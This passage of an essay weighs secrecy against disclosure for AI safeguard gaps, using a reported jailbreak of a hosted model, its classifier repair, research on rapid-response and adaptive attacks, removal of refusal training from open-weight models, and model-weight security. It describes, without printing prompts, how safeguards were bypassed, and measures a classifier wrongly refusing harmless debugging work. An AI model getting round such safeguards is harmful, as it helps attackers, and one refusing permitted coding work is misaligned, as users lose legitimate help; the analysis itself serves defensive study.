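Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an outside measurement. Mercor ran both versions on its own benchmarks and counted the tasks they solved at the first attempt:

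| Benchmark | June version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, overall | about 65% | 54.8% |
| Software engineering, connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software engineering, debugging from operating data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional tasks done by an AI agent | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, where the July version solved about 28% fewer tasks. The classifier probably interrupted more debugging tasks than this drop suggests, because Opus 4.8 will have solved some of the tasks it received. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, though comparing two versions can't rule out other changes. The repaired model still led Mercor's software ranking, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

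Katie Moussouris had predicted something like this. She coauthored the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and runs Luta Security, which helps organizations handle the ones reported to them. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published while the model was offline, she argued that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

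Moussouris was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, but she was right that blocking it would hurt defenders. Amazon's researchers had made requests that defenders also make, so the classifier couldn't cleanly separate defenders from attackers. After the model returned, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* complained that the organizations most in need of help would never qualify for Mythos 5 and would have to use the weaker model. Moussouris also suspects that a visible refusal shows an attacker what the classifier catches.

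Anthropic has promised to reduce the false alarms. If it does, the drawback of this repair will have been partly temporary, but Anthropic will have to make sure that reducing them doesn't reopen the gap.

### Did the bypass help attackers?

Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said such demonstrations were the main one, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), though security teams often use them to understand and repair flaws.

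Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. On those results, the gap gave attackers almost no added capability, and neither keeping it secret nor repairing it withheld anything from them.

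Anthropic had a strong interest in this being true, and it ran the tests itself. But Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led an open letter that also argued the same issue exists in other leading models. More than 40 people had signed it within two days of the order, and Techzine later counted more than a hundred experts who wanted the government to withdraw the order. However, Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's report, so their signatures are evidence of what experts know about AI models in general, not of what Amazon found.

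Anthropic's argument also predates this dispute. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of AI from its bug bounty if other tools already made them possible, and gave finding a vulnerability in open-source software as one example.

This argument leaves open, though, whether the jailbreak would have let Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models miss. Weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in the code that Amazon's researchers used, but those were either already known or planted by the researchers. Anthropic says that the technique didn't expose any ability unique to Mythos-class models, but that claim covers only what was in the report. The critics' complaint about the repair makes this open question look more serious. If defenders lose a lot when Fable 5 hands their debugging to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 must be considerably better at some of that work, and an attacker with the jailbreak might have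 benefited too.

### What outsiders could check

Amazon's report remained unpublished. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that when governments ask for its advice on security risks, "we don't share the details of these discussions." Fortune (2026) confirmed that Anthropic privately gave Moussouris a copy and asked for her opinion. She believes she is the only outside expert who has read it.

The idea behind the technique was public almost at once. Anthropic summarized it in one sentence of its June 12 statement, and within three days Moussouris had described the researchers' method on her company's blog. So secrecy covered the exact prompts, code samples and results, but not what a skilled reader would need to attempt something similar.

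Outsiders could try the idea immediately on other companies' models, and from July 1 on the repaired Fable 5, but not on the original Fable 5, which nobody could access anymore. They also couldn't repeat Anthropic's comparison on the same code or work out how it got the 99% figure. Anyone judging whether the government overreacted therefore has to rely mostly on Anthropic, an expert it chose, and anonymous officials.

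### What the episode says about secrecy

If the public needed protection, it came from taking Fable 5 offline rather than from keeping the details secret. Amazon told the government about the gap, almost nobody saw the details, and the developer closed it within three weeks, but attackers couldn't use the jailbreak on Fable 5 for most of that time because the model was offline. Amazon could have posted its whole report on June 13 without exposing Fable 5 to any attack before the repair, although readers might have tried the technique on other models.

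Suppose Anthropic had left the model online and taken 19 days to repair it in secret. If others needed 100 days on average to rediscover the technique, the slow rate in the delay calculation, attackers would have had it for less than two of the 19 days. If others needed only two days on average, the fast rate, attackers would have had it for about 17. The fast rate seems closer to the truth for a jailbreak this simple. Some programmers may have stumbled on it during ordinary work without realizing that they had got past a safeguard.

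The episode is more useful as evidence of how outside pressure gets a gap repaired. Anthropic repaired this one after an outsider intervened, as critics of secrecy would expect, but the outsider was a government that could shut the product down, and it didn't need to publish the technique to get the repair. Telling someone with power over the developer may therefore be an alternative to telling everyone. The risk is that the developer repairs whatever that party is worried about. Anthropic considered this jailbreak minor, and the repair made its model noticeably worse at debugging.

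One episode can't show what would have happened if Amazon had reported the gap only to Anthropic and agreed on a deadline. Anthropic might have fixed it quietly in a week or decided that it wasn't worth fixing. In the meantime, attackers might have used the jailbreak or ignored it because free tools were as good.

Anthropic has since tried to make the next report go more smoothly, through steps that don't require publishing a technique. It opened a program for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, which it would judge with the scale it was drafting. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing.

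### Can a developer block a whole family?

The Fable 5 classifier targeted one reported technique. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) had tested whether a developer could block many related jailbreaks after seeing very few of them. The paper is two years old and covered GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, but it is still a useful test of the idea.

Researchers showed the defender one successful example of each of six published types of jailbreak. An AI model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that screens what users type. Afterward they attacked the system with new jailbreaks of the same six types and with altered versions that the defender had never seen.

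The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same types of attack by 99.6% on average, and of the altered versions by 93.6%. Without the imitations, about 12% of all these attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the classifier had the full set. Peng and colleagues also tried filters that look for patterns in the text, which are closer to blocking a particular prompt. These worked well against the same types but lost much more of their effect against the altered versions than the classifier did.

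The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. This result isn't really comparable to what happened to Fable 5, though it looks much better. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on a general collection of ChatGPT conversations, and most ChatGPT users don't write anything like those six types of jailbreak, whereas what Amazon's researchers had written resembles ordinary programming work.

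Secrecy suits this kind of repair quite well, because the developer needs one example and gains nothing when the public has it too. Peng and colleagues also point out that attackers who learn how a developer responds to jailbreaks may design new ones to get around that response, which is a reason to keep the repair's design private.

But they say the developer has to hear about the jailbreak quickly and be able to update its system quickly, and they assume it can recognize a harmful answer after the model has given it. A fast repair is not enough if a single answer can do great damage, because the attacker will already have that answer. Rapid response works better against someone who needs the model's help over weeks, as a person planning a complicated attack might.

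### Google's slower route

Google treats jailbreaks as a long-term training problem. It pays outsiders who report security flaws in its AI products, but it excluded jailbreaks when it relaunched its bug bounty program in October 2025. Google said it doesn't think a bug bounty is "the right format for addressing content-related issues," according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

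Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) asks people to report safeguard gaps through the feedback function inside each product, because it records details such as the model version. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the problem and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training."

This conflicts less with Peng and colleagues than it may seem to, because a developer can retrain a classifier while the slower work on the model continues. A company can block a technique this week and still treat the underlying weakness as a problem to solve next year.

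The choice of repair affects how long a finder would have to keep a gap secret. A finder can agree to stay silent for a few weeks while a new classifier is added, then check whether the technique still works. Long-term training may not close the gap on any particular day, so a promise to stay silent until it closes could last indefinitely. An unpaid finder has less reason to make that promise. Google may be moving toward the faster approach, since it is one of the companies helping Anthropic draft the severity scale.

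### Attackers who adapt to the repair

Peng and colleagues chose their altered jailbreaks in advance, so nobody studied the retrained classifier and then tried to beat it, as a determined attacker would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who did adapt. The defenses were designed to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defenses, but most failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them.

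That is a bad result for anyone who hopes to close a family of jailbreaks for good. Its implications for commercial models are less clear, because the researchers tested each defense in isolation and gave the attackers plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, not how long that would take. A developer with several layers of safeguards and the power to ban accounts may still make the search for a jailbreak slow and expensive. Even so, the AI Security Institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 as OpenAI improved its safeguards between rounds of testing.

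A developer can close a reported jailbreak in days or weeks, but the technique may still be worth keeping secret after that. Explaining a software flaw is usually fairly safe for people who have installed the patch, but the full details of a repaired jailbreak can give an adaptive attacker a starting point for the next variant. The developer will therefore have to be ready to repair the gap again.

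## What open-weight models leave for secrecy to protect

Developers can keep repairing their hosted models, but attackers can also use open-weight models, which have become good at hacking. According to Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, it is too late to keep AI's offensive abilities away from malicious users, because freely available models are already extremely useful to them. Hiding a jailbreak of a hosted model may therefore seem pointless, since attackers can download another model instead.

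This objection runs together three effects of open-weight models, and they matter to secrecy in different ways.

Developers can't patch released copies of an open-weight model, so keeping a gap in one secret doesn't give them time to fix it. A jailbreak of a hosted model adds only what open-weight models can't yet do, because attackers can use an open-weight model instead. In the case of Fable 5, that was almost nothing, if Anthropic is right that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Attackers can also practice on open-weight models, and some jailbreaks carry over to hosted models.

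### Why downloaded safeguards are easy to remove

The main safeguard that comes with downloaded weights is refusal training. This training works by adjusting the model's weights, and someone who has the weights can adjust them again. The AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this often makes refusal training easy to reverse. Nobody can see the attempts or ban the person making them, and one skilled person can share an altered copy with any number of unskilled people.

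According to the summary of the talk by Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones. The summary doesn't explain whether that figure refers to time or something else, and Davies didn't mention it in the talk. He said only that there had been "much, much less progress" where attackers can change the weights directly.

The latest results give little reason to expect that developers can build safeguards that survive tampering. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers there and at FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. This is a yes-or-no result, though, and the effort required also matters. A safeguard that took experts a month to remove would count as defeated just like one that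 took an hour, but it would hold back far more people, at least until someone shared an altered copy of the model.

A developer could also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that attackers have less to recover. This suits subjects that honest users can do without, but works less well for hacking because good programming requires much of the same knowledge.

Someone who finds a jailbreak in an open-weight model after its release protects very little by keeping it secret, because attackers can remove the model's refusals instead. The finder might still do some good by warning companies that run the model for their own customers, since those companies can add a classifier. The classifier would protect their service, but an attacker can avoid it by downloading the weights.

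### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

An open-weight model's value as a substitute depends on how far it trails the best hosted models. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time since a hosted model first performed as well.

In general ability, open-weight models have lagged closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, according to a May estimate by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. That amounts to roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other comparisons give longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.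 However, private testers may use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and if those companies run the models badly, the gap will look larger than it is.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking mostly fall between four and eight months. In July, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lbath and colleagues compared scores on twelve security benchmarks and got about 8 months.

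The lag was also measured by when each ability was first documented on real software. Open-weight models took about 10 months to follow the first AI system that could find and confirm flaws without human help, and almost 14 months to do it as accurately as an expert. These figures are upper limits, because a model may have an ability before anybody writes about it.

It's hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

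No comparable public figure seems to exist for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cyber results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models in its comparison. This measures how often the model answers, but not how good its answers are. Until someone measures their quality, it seems prudent to assume that a universal biology jailbreak of a leading hosted model gives attackers help they can't get from open-weight models.

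### What attackers can already download

Open-weight models can catch up quickly on a particular ability, but in July Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was still well behind the best US models at cyberattacks. The British and American institutes tested it just before the planned release of its weights. They had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so the gap is roughly what an attacker would have gained from a perfect jailbreak. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the US models reached step 28.5. The models were also given 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The US models produced the most severe kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code they like, for about 20 of the flaws, while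 Kimi K3 produced none of that kind.

GLM-5.3 came out the following month. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison of safeguards warrants some caution. Anthropic had less obvious reason to exaggerate how close a free model had come to its own.

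By then, hosted models had improved. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of building exploits, while Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. So in late August, an attacker with GLM-5.3 would have gained little from a jailbreak that gave them the abilities of Mythos Preview, but quite a lot from one that gave them those of Mythos 5.

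Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the new version reaches users, so anyone can search them for flaws the update will fix. In October, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 alone to turn these changes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). A victim would only have had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

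The Russian news item *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. Each attack also needed an unpublished flaw to escape the sandbox where the browser runs web pages, and the model rediscovered the same flaw all six times. These rediscoveries aren't independent, since the same model made them, but they suggest that several attackers using this free model would find the same flaw. Mozilla has since fixed the flaw. The approach failed against Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying.

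An attacker trying to break into computers through Firefox that autumn therefore had little need for a secret jailbreak of a hosted model, though an attacker targeting Chrome might have had more use for one.

### What only the best hosted models can do

On some harder tasks, the gap is wider than a lag of a few months suggests. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on finding flaws in 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had no source code, internet access or hints about where to look. Each could write up to 3 million tokens (word fragments) per component and had to support every report with a program that crashed Windows. An automated judge reran the programs and removed duplicates. The researchers then estimated what the flaws would be worth under Microsoft's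 bug bounty rules.

| Model | Access | Unique flaws | Estimated bounty value | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | hosted | 116 | $296,500 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | hosted | 56 | $160,000 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | hosted | 25 | $57,500 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open-weight | 19 | $68,000 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 15 | $30,000 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 13 | $38,000 | $386 |
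| GPT-6 Luna | hosted, low-cost | 4 | $11,000 | $23 |

GPT-6 Sol found six to nine times as many flaws as the open-weight models. By contrast, the length of hacking task that AI can handle only about doubles over the 5.7-month lag that Lyptus Research estimated. GLM-5.3 found the fewest flaws of the three open-weight models, although it had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker therefore depends on which hosted model it unlocks. For this kind of work, a jailbreak of GPT-6 Sol could help a great deal. A jailbreak of Grok 4.7 would help little, because DeepSeek's free model found flaws with a higher total value at a twentieth of the cost. A jailbreak of Luna would help even less.

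An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 20 times for the price of running Sol once, but might not find many more flaws by doing so. DeepSeek's model found 10 flaws in the first third of its budget, 7 in the second and 2 in the last, while Sol found 43 in its last third. Starting over might turn up different flaws, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this with the open-weight models.

The ranking could differ on other tasks. Three components that read disk images account for three quarters of the flaws, and each model had only one try at each component. Ten of Kimi K3's 16 rejected reports failed because the accompanying programs took too long to build, so the table may understate its ability. A crash also falls short of a working attack. But the ranking is consistent with Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which found that the best hosted models still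 had a clear advantage on the hardest tasks, apparently more because they can keep a long operation going after setbacks than because they know more about security.

### How long a secret can matter

Suppose attackers can download an equally helpful model L days after a tester finds a jailbreak of a hosted one, and the developer needs T days for the repair. Secrecy can then help only for the shorter of these two periods. If we call the shorter one m, the formula from the delay calculation becomes

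protected time = (1 − e^(−rm))/r

At the slow rate, others need 100 days on average to rediscover the jailbreak. With a 14-day repair, secrecy still protects for 13.1 days as long as open-weight models are at least two weeks behind. Their lag matters only when the repair is slow or impossible. With no repair, secrecy protected for 100 days in the original calculation. That falls to 70 days if open-weight models catch up in four months, and to 88 if they need seven.

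But the lag starts when the hosted model is released, not when the jailbreak is discovered. If the lag is four months and a tester finds the jailbreak three months after the release, only about 30 days are left, and secrecy adds 26 days of protection. So open-weight models hardly affect the case for a short embargo, but they greatly weaken the case for keeping a jailbreak of one particular model secret for years.

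L also varies by ability. It is zero for anything open-weight models can already do, such as turning a published Firefox fix into an attack, so the objection succeeds in those cases. The objection is weakest for abilities that only the newest hosted models have, which currently seem to include finding dozens of unknown flaws in Windows.

Attackers may switch to open-weight models before these have fully caught up with closed ones, because a downloaded model is unmonitored and often cheaper. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 and cost an estimated $46 per run, compared with about $85. Attackers who can't afford the hardware needed for the largest open-weight models will have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

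All this assumes that the jailbreak works on only one model. If the developer's next model has the same weakness, the jailbreak also unlocks whatever capabilities that model adds, and open-weight models have to catch up again. Keeping such a weakness secret can therefore stay useful for much longer than the lag.

Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting the best models delays the spread of their abilities "by months only" and that defenders should assume attackers have those abilities. Anthropic's experience suggests that defenders can do a lot in a few months, but not everything. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. A jailbreak that let attackers use Mythos Preview during that time would have undone part of that head start.

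Outside software maintainers have fixed the flaws much more slowly. Lbath and colleagues count that by early November, maintainers had fixed the flaws in 25% of the 1,871 reports that a security firm had reviewed for Anthropic, and in 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent them directly. The head start has so far done little about the flaws that are still open.

### Before an open release

Keeping a safeguard gap secret can help more before an open-weight model is released than after, as long as nobody steals the weights. If a tester reports the gap privately then, the developer can still retrain the model, delay its release or decide to offer the model only as a hosted service before any attacker has a copy.

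Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 in August on safety grounds and gave launch partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay this way before. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, eWeek reports, so at least some defenders had a chance to prepare.

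But the delay doesn't seem to have produced a lasting safeguard. Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, which were public within weeks. By the end of September, Anthropic's researchers had found the safeguards easy to bypass.

Moonshot AI opened access to Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI announced that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. The testers hadn't needed a technique to get around the safeguards, so there was none to keep secret. With four days' warning, a developer can still cancel a release, but it probably can't retrain the model and test it again. If it releases the weights and publishes a safer version later, attackers can keep using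 the old one.

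## Gaps in the protection of model weights

Attackers who want abilities that no open-weight model has yet can jailbreak a hosted model or try to steal its weights. Secrecy is easier to justify for weaknesses that could lead to theft than for jailbreaks, because outsiders are less likely to find those weaknesses and nobody can undo a theft. How much secrecy helps depends on who the attackers are and whether the developer is fixing the problem.

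### How a weight-security gap differs from a jailbreak

| | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Gap in weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders find it by using the product? | Yes, anyone with an account can try | Usually not |
| How many attackers could exploit it? | Potentially everyone who has the technique | Few, though probably more each year |
| How long does a repair take? | Often days or weeks for one technique | From hours to years |
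| Can the developer undo the harm? | It can cut off further help, but not take back answers | No, a thief keeps the model |
| Does publishing help others defend themselves? | Sometimes, if their models have the same weakness | Rarely, unless they use the same equipment |

People can look for a jailbreak by typing prompts. A weakness in weight security is usually in the company's own systems, buildings or staff, so an outsider has to break the law to test it and may get caught. Other people should therefore take longer to rediscover such a weakness than a jailbreak. A flaw in a commercial product the developer has bought is an exception, because anyone else who owns the product can study it.

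Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training their own model on a better model's answers. US agencies accused six AI firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Secrecy about weight security does not prevent distillation, but distillation usually produces an imperfect imitation rather than the original model that a thief would get by stealing the weights.

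Fewer attackers could exploit a gap in weight security than a jailbreak, because stealing a model is much harder than pasting in a prompt. Publishing the details would do most harm if it let a criminal gang carry out a theft that only an intelligence agency could otherwise have planned. AI may be increasing the number of capable attackers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to help attackers who have few resources. According to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to help them reach OpenAI's private code during a security test in September 2026. Private code isn't the same as model weights, but many attackers would want it too.

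A developer can close some gaps within hours, for instance by withdrawing one account's access. Closing others requires new hardware or a different kind of data center. The research institute RAND warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that some of the most demanding measures may take years.

Long repairs are a problem for secrecy, and the delay calculation needs a change to show how big a problem. With a jailbreak, it makes sense to count the days on which attackers have the technique. With weights, one successful theft does nearly all the damage, so what matters is the chance that a hostile party learns of the gap at any time before the repair:

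chance of discovery before repair = 1 − e^(−rT)

If a gap takes 100 days to discover on average, the chance that someone discovers it before it is repaired is 13% for a 14-day repair but over 99.9% for a two-year repair. If discovery takes seven years on average, about as long as the secret software flaws in Ablon and Bogart's study stayed out of public view, the chance is 25% for the two-year repair. Some people who discover the gap would still fail to steal anything. But a developer that needs two years can't rely on secrecy alone unless the gap is very hard to find, and even a 25% chance is high when the harm is permanent.

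A stolen model loses value as open-weight models catch up. But a thief who takes an unreleased model gets a longer lead, and can also train a better model starting from the stolen one.

Publishing a gap in how a developer protects its model weights doesn't help customers or rivals fix it, because customers have nothing to install and rivals can't repair another company's network. In Swire's terms, such a gap is a military secret. If several developers use the same vulnerable equipment, they and its maker all need the details, but a private warning would provide them.

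### Why a stolen model has almost no safeguards

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the safeguards on the developer's servers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that many safeguards are in the weights themselves. But a thief can train the model to stop refusing requests, as people already do with open-weight models.

A thief would presumably gain about as much from the weights of Fable 5 as from those of the less restricted Mythos 5, because both have the same underlying model.

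Theft of a model's weights could be worse than an open release. Before publishing weights, a developer can test what people could do with them and leave some dangerous knowledge out of the training, but it has less reason to do so if it expects to keep the weights on its own servers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights might come without any of the usual mitigations, and that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that make companies careful.

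Running a stolen model is comparatively easy. According to RAND, a thief needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

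A thief therefore doesn't need a jailbreak, so a developer that guards its jailbreaks carefully and its weights carelessly is protecting the wrong secret.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attacks into five classes by the attacker's skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. From the third level up, it recommended multiple independent layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others.

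| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies and disloyal employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
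| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | 8 |

The first two levels are mostly good practices that many companies already follow. At SL3, a developer has to assume that an attacker may be an employee, or may have spent more time studying the system than the people who built it. SL4 requires real sacrifices in convenience and productivity. At SL5, the weights stay on a network that connects to the outside world only when the model is serving users.

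RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top security level, and that it would probably take help from national security agencies. It didn't say how many years each level would take. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a standard for that level, gives developers a target, but they still have to build the protections. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, has proposed a national program to reach SL5 quickly.

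The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, neither hiding gaps nor fixing them will reliably keep those states out, and secrecy is useful mainly against other attackers.

### Where developers stand

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be at about SL3 or slightly below. That should stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency.

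Anthropic has said fairly openly which attackers it is trying to stop. Its ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is meant to protect against criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that attack many targets with known techniques. It doesn't cover states that target the company with new techniques, and Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against those states. The evaluation criticized the company for not setting a quantitative threshold for its security measures.

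On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is well enough protected against hackers working for China and other governments, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, thinks they aren't fully at SL3.

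Anthropic disputed the assessments, which it said RAND had made without access to its internal systems. Reuters couldn't verify the story. But Faisal reports that in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and governments that use chains of unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections. It also acknowledged that no leading developer is secure against them. The dispute is therefore about whether Anthropic has fully reached SL3, since the company doesn't claim it could stop a top-priority operation by a major power.

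The other developers are harder to judge. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, puts leading firms at roughly SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, had to estimate their level because nobody states it publicly. Some developers had made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the two companies in the news may not be the weakest.

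As of December 2025, that report had identified no confirmed public case of weight theft. But RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The report and RAND may differ only over whether a leak counts as theft.

A lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of good security. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had copied a model's weights would have good reason to use them in secret, and the developer might not know they had been stolen.

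Intruders have reached things other than model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used models without permission. One was Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without the classifiers that block dangerous biology answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April. It contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, and nobody took any weights.

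Anthropic published an account of the incident after the details could no longer help anyone use that route. The contractors and whoever sent the tip knew about the gap, which suggests that a company shouldn't assume nobody knows about a gap just because its own staff don't.

Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that companies are trying to improve by recruiting people with experience of state espionage, and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. This is consistent with RAND's advice that, from SL4 on, a company needs staff with specific experience of state attackers. Outsiders can't tell from these hires how far either company has got.

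### What critics can still object to

If capable states already know about a gap, secrecy won't stop them. RAND assumes that such states hold many unreported software flaws and use some methods outside experts don't know about. Keeping quiet about a gap that only they could exploit may therefore achieve very little, and the developer needs to fix it or keep its most dangerous model somewhere safer.

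But many gaps would also be useful to criminals, disloyal employees and less capable states. One country's agency may know about a weakness without sharing it, and may even have reasons to keep others from using it. Publication would give these other attackers the details, so secrecy still has some value against them even if it has none against the agency.

RAND recommends both outside review and secrecy. It calls for outside security reviews from SL2 on, and by SL3 for an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code. At SL4, the company should also identify which details of its weight security are sensitive. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because secrecy is only an extra obstacle on top of protection that has to hold even against people who have studied it.

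Another objection is that secrecy can hide low spending. Security costs money and slows research, and a developer racing its competitors has a reason to put it off. *OpenAI και Anthropic* (Κυανούρας, 2026), a Greek account of the *Financial Times* story, lists stricter access controls and limits on how staff handle research data among the measures that could delay new models. Anthropic acknowledged that it needs to invest more in defending against advanced state threats. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the risks the companies describe and what they spend on security. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require them to.

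This is the better of the two objections. Customers can notice when a chatbot answers questions it should refuse, but not when its weights are poorly protected. Even a theft might not become public, since California's SB 53 requires a report only if someone has died or been injured as a result.

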